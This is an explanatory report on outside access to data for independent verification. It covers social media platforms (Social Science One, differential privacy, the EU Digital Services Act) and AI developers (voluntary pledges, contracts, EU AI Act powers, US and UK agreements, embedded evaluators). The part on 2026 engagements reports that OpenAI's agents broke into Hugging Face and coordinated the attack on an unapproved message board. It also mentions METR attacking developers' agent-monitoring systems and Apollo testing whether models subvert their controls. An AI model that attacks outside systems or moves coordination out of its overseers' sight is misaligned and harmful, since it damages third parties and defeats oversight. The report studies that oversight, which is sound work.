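An application programming interface (API) lets a researcher's software request data from a platform. For years, Twitter gave academics free access to its API, and Facebook's owner, Meta, offered CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts. Twitter, now called X, withdrew free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

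X still sells access to its data, but in *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) list its high fees among the reasons researchers now struggle to get data. They also describe TikTok's research interface as incomplete and full of faults. The companies had offered these tools voluntarily and could change them at will. A team that had tracked false stories on Twitter since 2020 had to pay, find another method or stop, and a new method would make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

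### Social Science One

Facebook's best-known curated dataset came from a partnership with Social Science One, an organisation that Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up in 2018. According to the Charles Koch Foundation, the partnership was meant to let independent academics use huge amounts of anonymised Facebook data for peer-reviewed research.

The main dataset took more than a year to arrive. Messing, whose team at Facebook produced it, dates its release to 17 January 2020 in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (2020). King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it covered 38 million web links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers. These included counts of the people in a given country, age group and month who had seen or clicked on a link.

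Facebook limited the data to links that users had shared publicly about 100 times or more, so a false story that circulated mainly in private messages might be missing. It also added random noise to the counts, using a method called differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person's actions from published statistics. Suppose 120 people, including Ana, clicked on a link. If Facebook published exact counts, someone who knew what the other 119 had done could work out that Ana clicked. Instead, Facebook adds a random number, positive or negative, to the count and publishes, say, 113. An observer can't tell whether the true count was 119 or 120, and so can't tell whether Ana clicked.

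The mathematical definition requires that adding or removing one action change the probability of any possible published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) sets the limit. One way to achieve this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. If the average size of the noise is 10, ε is 1/10, and the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105. Any number Facebook published would then be at most 10.5% more likely under one version of Ana's behaviour than the other.

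Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* calls this protection "action-level" because it gives users plausible deniability about each action in the data. Protection for a user's whole history is weaker. In the example, if Ana had taken 50 actions that the dataset counted, the limit for all 50 together would be e^5, or about 148, which would give her little protection. Facebook says its method also gives some user-level protection.

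The noise matters most for small counts. In the example, it will be between −30 and +30 about 95% of the time, which hardly affects a link with 120,000 clicks. But if only four people over 65 in one country clicked on a link, the published count has a one-in-three chance of being negative.

Noise can also bias a study that covers many links. If the true counts have a variance of 200 across links and the noise has the same variance, the published counts will have a variance of about 400. A researcher who uses these counts to predict something else, such as votes, will find a relationship half as strong as the real one. Since she knows the variance of the noise, she can subtract it to correct the estimate. King helped develop such corrections for the Facebook data, and warns that without them noise can also exaggerate a relationship or reverse its direction.

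The dataset had another fault, which researchers couldn't correct in this way because they didn't know about it. On 10 September 2021, almost 20 months after the release, Facebook announced that its US figures left out every user whose political leanings it couldn't detect. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* explains that the announcement came only weeks after the original research note appeared. The missing users were probably less interested in politics than those included, so studies using the data could have made Americans on Facebook look more political than they were.

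Facebook described the omission as an accident. The academics had statistical guarantees about the noise, but no guarantee that the company had included the right users in the data.

### Clean rooms

In a clean room, researchers log in to a controlled environment, analyse the data there and take out only their results. The company can allow more detailed analysis than it could with a public file, because individual records stay inside. This protects personal data in the same way that de facto white-box access protects model weights.

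The researcher gives up some independence in return. A company that runs the clean room can record every analysis, and might learn what a critic is investigating before she publishes. It could also provide too little computing power or forbid the software she needs.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) deals with part of this problem. When a regulator requires a secure environment, its operator must document that researchers will have enough computing power for the project. Platforms may not restrict standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request permits it. The operator must still keep logs that identify each user, and the operator may be the platform. A university or another third party may run the environment instead, which would suit research that could embarrass the platform.

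### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms affected politics. The researchers could run experiments on users' Facebook and Instagram feeds, so the project went much further than releasing a dataset.

King and Persily recommended professors Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to the company. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, Stroud and Tucker then invited other members of Social Science One, and nearly all accepted. No regulator took part in the selection, and there was no open competition.

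The academics took no money from Facebook. Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was crucial to their independence. But Meta's own researchers worked with users' raw records, and several Meta employees were coauthors of the papers. Members of the team and an independent observer told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data the team requested and had not tried to influence the research. This is good evidence that Meta cooperated, although academics can only request data they know exist.

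The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Some of the experiments changed participants' feeds, for example by removing reshared posts. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the observer's conclusion that such changes did not reduce polarisation during the election. Removing reshared posts reduced people's political knowledge.

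The observer, or rapporteur, was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who followed the project throughout. His verdict in *Science*, which he discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press, was that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". They could work freely because Meta had decided to let them.

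The results also became outdated quickly. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the experiments because the platforms have changed so much. One experiment replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, but Instagram began relying much more heavily on algorithms in the summer of 2021, two years before the findings came out.

### Access as a legal right

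The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives researchers a legal way to obtain data from online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, roughly a tenth of the population. About 25 services meet that threshold.

Article 40 of the Act creates two routes to platform data. In one, researchers apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Both universities and nonprofit organisations can use this route. An early policy brief by the think tank interface found that applicants still faced significant hurdles, and that the Commission had asked 17 platforms how they were complying.

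Researchers need a regulator's approval to access data that are not public. They may request, for example, histories of what users saw, content moderation records or the results of tests on new features. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, or the measures that platforms take against them.

Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where a platform is based decides whether a researcher gets access to the platform's data. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher can apply to the deciding coordinator directly or through the coordinator in her university's country, which gives a non-binding first opinion.

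Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets seven conditions for becoming a "vetted researcher" (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 40 DSA*). Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data in October 2025, on the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. In February 2026, the Irish regulator told them that they did not meet five of the seven conditions.

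| Condition | Result for Goanta and Iamnitchi's team |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Failed. Documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator |
| Is independent of commercial interests | Failed. Too little explanation |
| Discloses funding | Not among the failures they report |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed. Too little proof |
| Needs the data, and for the period requested | Failed. Too little justification |
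| Will use the data to study systemic risks or measures against them | Not among the failures they report |
| Will publish the results free of charge | Failed. Unclear how publication would protect personal data |

Both researchers work full time at Dutch universities, so they could easily have met the first condition. They had treated the application like a request for research funding, but later concluded that it was a legal procedure that needed to involve a university's lawyers, data protection staff and security officers from the start.

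### The request and the platform's objections

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". This must state the dates when access begins and ends, and the technical and legal arrangements. It also includes a summary of the research topic and the data. The regulator publishes an overview on the portal, so the public can see which platforms have to provide which data, even if the data remain confidential.

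The regulator decides where researchers analyze the data. It may require the platform to send them the data or to put the data in a secure environment from which they can't remove it. The regulator weighs the sensitivity of the data and the platform's trade secrets against the needs of the research. The platform must also provide the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs.

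A platform may ask the regulator to amend the request only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

To assess a claim about trade secrets or security, the regulator considers whether the platform has substantiated it, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned arrangements already reduce the risk. In its explanation of the rules, the Commission says that commercial considerations should lead to a different means of access, not an automatic refusal.

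| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Objection to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Ruling on the objection | Regulator | 15 days |
| Written request for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choice of mediator and start of mediation | Regulator and platform | 20 working days |
| Mediation | All parties | 40 working days |

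The platform pays for the mediation, and the regulator may decline to take part. If the parties don't agree, the regulator's ruling stands. A case that used all the time shown in the table would take about 33 weeks. The platform may go to court at any stage, which could make the case last longer. The law firm Matheson thinks that a platform disputing a researcher's right to any data might have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, which have short deadlines.

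### Results by late 2026

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applicants wanted data from social media companies, and some were interested in platforms' AI features.

On 16 September, more than ten months after the portal opened, the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on her talk. Regulators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. Because no requests had been approved, platforms had had nothing to object to, and the mediation process remained untested.

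Enforcement has moved faster for public data. The Commission has opened several proceedings, accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and fined X in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. The Commission is thus willing to punish a company, but these cases don't show how it would deal with a disputed trade secret.

The system may have started slowly because applicants and regulators were new to the process and because one national authority handles most of the platforms. Goanta and Iamnitchi support strict safeguards for such sensitive data, even though their own application was rejected. It is too early to call the system a failure, but it has produced little research so far.

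The Act now directly covers one major AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional requirements, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then apply for non-public data about ChatGPT's risks in the EU, such as records of how its filters handle illegal content.

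Researchers would be much less likely to obtain the weights. The Act doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word to mean prepared, aggregated datasets. OpenAI could also make a strong case that the weights are a trade secret. Unlike researchers, the Commission can require a company to explain the design and testing of its algorithms.

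### How much of this applies to AI models

Differential privacy adds noise to data so that researchers can learn about a whole population without learning about any one person. This works for platform data such as Facebook's, which are mostly records about people, but it can't protect a model's weights, which a thief could copy and use. A verifier needs a model that works, and if the noise is small enough for the model to work, a thief can use it too. Differential privacy is more useful for an AI company's records of conversations with users, which are personal data like Facebook's.

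AI models are easier to re-examine than platforms, because a developer can save a model and run it again years later, while nobody can recreate the Facebook of 2020 with its users and their behaviour. A verifier should ask the developer to keep the examined version, along with its filters and settings, so that another team can repeat the tests.

Platform research can also take longer than most checks of AI models. A study of an election is still valuable three years later, but a verifier deciding whether a model is safe to release can't wait eight months for access.

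Despite these differences, the company in both cases controls which records outsiders see, whether the records are correct, and how long access lasts. The experience of platform researchers is most useful on these points.

Verifiers need a way to find out what records exist. The EU requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, and researchers may request data that a catalogue leaves out. According to Weller, the catalogues have so far been superficial. An AI developer could give its verifier a confidential index of training runs, saved checkpoints and internal test reports. The contract should specify how detailed the index must be and define "data" to include original logs and documents, not only summaries prepared for the verifier.

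The missing Facebook users show why a verifier should check the records against a second source, preferably one created for another purpose. For example, she could compare a developer's training logs with its bills for computing power. If the logs account for only 60% of the machine-hours on the bills, she should ask about the other 40%. She could not detect an omission from the logs alone, whether it was accidental or deliberate.

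The closure of CrowdTangle is a reason to put the duration of access in writing. Under Article 40, the request sets an end date, and the regulator, not the platform, decides whether a researcher has lost the right to continue. An AI company's contract with a verifier could give this decision to an independent body. Article 40 also requires researchers to publish their results, whereas some AI companies reserve the right to remove findings from a verifier's report.

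The EU's slow start strengthens the case for approving a standing pool of AI verifiers before a new model is ready. Vetted status under Article 40 covers a single project, so a research team must prove its independence and security again for each new project.

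## Access by promise, by contract and by legal power

Most outside verifiers have access by the AI developer's choice, so a developer that turns one away usually risks only criticism. By contrast, an online platform that ignores a regulator's data request under the Digital Services Act risks a fine. A verifier can complain in public if a developer breaks a promise of access, and can sue if it breaks a contract. If the law requires access, an authority can fine the developer and sometimes take its product off the market.

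### The September 2026 promises

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods produce the intended behaviour. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," Amodei wrote, and he called on governments to require the same of other companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

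*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably to the proposal within days. Welcoming a proposal is a weaker promise than adopting it, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. US law entitles federal examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, but METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has no such right at Anthropic. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company.

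Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Expelling the team would damage the company's reputation, because it has publicised the access, which had begun by 15 October according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Withholding one training log would do less damage, since outsiders might never hear about it. A US regulator could conceivably treat a broken public promise as deception of customers or investors, but a fine wouldn't give the verifier the log.

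### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

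The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the outcome as continued self-regulation.

In December the companies agreed on dates with the White House. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

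Hiring an auditor is also a smaller commitment than giving the auditor access like an employee's. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined. One developer could give a specialist team three months with its training logs while another gave a consultant a week with its policy documents, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

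### What a contract adds

A contract can specify which models and records the verifier may access, on what dates, and what it may do with them. If the developer withholds a listed log, the verifier can sue, but damages would probably be small because a verifier that has received its fee has lost little money. A court might order the developer to produce the log, but perhaps not until long after the model's release. A verifier that hopes to work with the developer again also has a reason not to sue.

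The public would benefit more from a contract term that takes effect without a court, such as the verifier's right to publish a list of what it requested and didn't receive. Contracts can also limit verifiers to a narrow inquiry. The outside investigators at OpenAI had agreed to seven questions, so they had no basis for insisting on more.

A small nonprofit negotiating alone with a large company has little bargaining power. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, published a common standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, their access to the system, and openness about how they conducted the evaluation. An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 has a principled reason to turn down work on worse terms.

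AEF-1 doesn't bind a developer until the developer accepts it in a contract, and a developer that dislikes its conditions can hire a less demanding evaluator. The standard would have more force if governments, insurers or large customers disregarded evaluations that didn't meet it.

### The European Union's powers

Among Western governments, the EU has the strongest powers to demand access to AI models. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the purpose, deadline and possible fines in each request.

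Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations, so a company might contest a demand for white-box access.

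A company that refuses access, ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task, and they must keep the data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. These rules protect developers but also give a reluctant developer grounds to argue that a particular log isn't necessary.

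Only the Commission, not METR or a university, can invoke these powers, although it may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The powers concern models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside them. That is a serious gap if, as Brundage and colleagues warn, developers use their most dangerous systems only in-house.

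The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on new general-purpose models. The EU's courts have therefore had no time to settle how far a developer can resist a demand for access. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the deadlines for high-risk systems (hiring software, for example).

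### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate those models for systemic risks, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to also have qualified independent evaluators test their models for these risks, and to give them enough time, information and access to do so properly.

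Signatories also agree that after release they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, or on hardware they supply.

A developer that has signed the Code may do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when, for the risk in question, its model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer makes this comparison itself but must justify it to the AI Office. The second is when the developer searched early and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

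Few people can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, so a company might fail to find an evaluator through no fault of its own. But a company that offered unattractive terms and received no applications could also claim the exception for companies that can't find an evaluator. The AI Office would need to see the terms to tell these cases apart.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments. Meta declined to sign. It must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance without the Code's outside evaluations.

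### The United States

US federal testing of AI models depends on agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. CAISI has no power to compel a company to share a model.

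Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

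The 30-day review window was a compromise between the 90 days in an earlier draft and the 14 that companies wanted, CGTN (2026) reported. The order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House agreed on a further voluntary framework with the industry in August but kept its text private. Outsiders therefore can't check what the companies agreed to or whether they are doing it.

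Members of Congress have also been refused. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company hadn't released the logs or fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A company faces no penalty for refusing one member's request, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

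California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that none were involved. It may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

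Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before release and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a different law, which would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The November outline is a set of principles, not yet a bill.

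### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute also works by agreement, and no British law obliges a developer to let it test a model. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that Microsoft signed agreements with the institute and CAISI on the same day, and that the British agreement was deliberately broader.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the British institute, although it had just promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had investigated OpenAI. A company can thus support outside evaluation and still turn away a particular evaluator, even a government's.

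The table compares the arrangements in all three jurisdictions.

| Arrangement | Access or disclosure | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pledge | Access, by the company's choice | Public criticism |
| White House Accord | A promise to hire an auditor, with no defined access | Political and public criticism |
| Evaluation contract, with or without AEF-1 | The access listed in the contract | The verifier can sue |
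| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Compels disclosure to the Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Compels access for the Commission and its experts | The same fine |
| EU Code of Practice | Access for outside evaluators, if the company signs | The company must show in another way that it obeys the Act |
| CAISI and UK institute agreements | Access, by agreement | No fine |
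| Executive Order 14409 | Access on request | No fine |
| California's SB 53 | Compels disclosure | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compels disclosure from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Would compel access | At least $1 million a day, and no release |

### The case for compulsory access

If access is voluntary, a company with good results loses little by admitting a verifier, while one with something to hide can refuse, delay or narrow the terms. Honest companies sometimes refuse too, so outsiders can't infer much from a refusal. Cooperating also takes staff time, causes delays and exposes secrets, and rivals avoid these burdens by staying out. A legal duty would impose them on every company.

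Trade-secret law is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The EU's trade secrets directive allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government may therefore owe compensation if it reveals a secret it had promised to protect. A company that knowingly submits data under published rules, in return for permission to sell its product, has a much weaker claim to compensation.

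An AI developer could reply that it needs no permission to sell a model today, so the government is offering it nothing in return. That argument would be stronger against a law that made secrets public than against one that let a few people examine them in confidence, so lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by choosing the second kind.

A more practical problem is that expertise is scarce, so an agency might have the right to inspect a model's activations but nobody able to interpret them. Article 92 partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to appoint outside experts. For the NSA's process, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have technical staff and secure facilities. The centres' sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They would still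 depend on the government, which matters if the government wants a favourable result.

The danger of concentrating secrets in one agency depends on what the agency receives. If it held copies of five companies' weights, one successful break-in could expose all five. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow the agency to hold such copies, whereas access through an interface under Article 92 would leave the weights with each developer. Inspectors would still have to read internal reports and lists of safeguard weaknesses, but they could read the most sensitive ones at the developer's offices and take away only their own conclusions.

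An agency with such powers could also misuse them. The Federation of American Scientists criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objects that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. An agency that could hold up releases might become slow or favour well-connected companies. One that could examine models but not license them would carry less of that risk.

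### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access can start quickly. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's pledge, whereas the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years after the AI Act entered into force. Britain's institute built its testing record without legal power to demand models. The Digital Services Act created a legal right to platform data, but that right has been slow to produce any access.

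Companies may also reveal more when they grant access willingly. A verifier with employee-like access can ask an engineer an unplanned question, but a company answering a legal demand will probably have its lawyers review every reply and send only what the demand covers. Staff who expect compulsory inspections might write less down. Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes when testing methods change, which in AI happens every few months.

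These advantages depend on the company's continued goodwill. A law could keep most of them by letting developers choose from a list of approved verifiers and agree on the methods with them. An authority would step in only if a developer refused every verifier or withheld a record the verifier needed. Developers would still have an incentive to cooperate, since refusing would lead to an inspection on terms they didn't set.

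In August, Amodei endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, and most brokerage firms have to join it. A similar body for AI could attract experts whom a government agency couldn't afford. But FINRA gets most of its money from the firms it regulates. To be financially independent, an AI version would need a levy that developers couldn't cut or withhold.

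## Working on site with employee-like access

Developers have voluntarily offered the most access on site, where a few verifiers now work inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and speak directly to staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a British research centre, uses much the same definition.

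Embedded verifiers stay at a company long enough to follow up what they find, take instructions only from their own organisation and report to people outside the company. Other outsiders who work in a company's offices have different arrangements. A visiting inspector comes for a few days with a fixed list of questions. A consultant does a task set by the client, who usually decides who sees the result. A secondee is employed by one organisation but works for a time under another's managers.

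Some engagements fall between these types. METR has twice sent people to attack a developer's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, once at Anthropic and once at OpenAI. Each exercise lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities, but had a single target and involved only one or two people.

### What an employee can see

In its fullest form, employee-like access includes a company computer and accounts, a desk in the office, everyday staff documents and messages, unreleased models, training records and private conversations with employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team equipment, workspace and internal tools.

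Developers commonly hold back customers' data, copies of the weights and anything outside the agreed subject. Nobody has given an embedded verifier the authority to halt a training run or a release.

The term "employee-like access" is vague because employees at a large company, such as a recruiter and the head of safety testing, can see different things. Anthropic's benchmark is the access its own risk-assessment teams have, which is much more useful to a verifier than an average employee's.

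### Three engagements in 2026

The shortest investigation took place at OpenAI in August, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators were two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

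The investigation was a short visit rather than an embedded engagement. It covered tens of thousands of agents and over a thousand transcripts in six days, according to *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* (Reed, 2026). To read a thousand transcripts by hand, each investigator would have had to finish more than 55 a day. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, by one of the investigators (Cotra, 2026), mentions the team's prompts and code, so the team probably used AI tools for some of the reading. The team had to keep to its seven agreed questions and could not test its explanations on the main model because it had no access to it.

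METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

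It is unclear how much of this work took place with employee-like access. On 15 October, nine weeks after the assessment began, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR such access. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

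Other ways of analysing the data gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

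METR's part covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within that run, METR may set its own priorities and change its tests as it learns more, which the August investigators could not do. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

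| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August to October | OpenAI, from November (Apollo's part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three | Equal to about two and a half full-time | Six |
| Duration | Six days | Just over 11 weeks | Four months |
| Total working days | 18 | About 140 | About 500, if all six work full time |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert their developers' controls |
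| What the company supplied | Transcripts of the agents' activity | Internal data, interviews, a private risk report and free use of models | Selected models and records, researchers' time, tools and computing power |
| Main limit on access | No queries to the main model | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models | Only what OpenAI agrees the task needs |

### Whether inside knowledge leads to better questions

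Supporters of embedding argue that verifiers must see how a company works to know what to ask. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the stage when outside verifiers usually test a model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

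METR's assessment provides some support. An outsider could have seen Anthropic's test scores rising faster, but the cause might simply have been that the company was using much more computing power. METR had the figures for computing power and was confident that the added computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

However, a well-chosen data request might have produced the same figures. Verifiers have also found serious faults by reviewing documents. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report using the report and some additional non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Embedding probably helps most when the verifier doesn't yet know which records exist.

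Learning how a company works also takes time, and the verifiers have had little. METR held fifteen interviews at Anthropic, fewer than three every two weeks. In a company of 3,000 people, that many interviews would reach one employee in 200. If the company suggests whom to interview, the verifier may hear mainly from people who share management's view, so its report should explain how it chose the interviewees.

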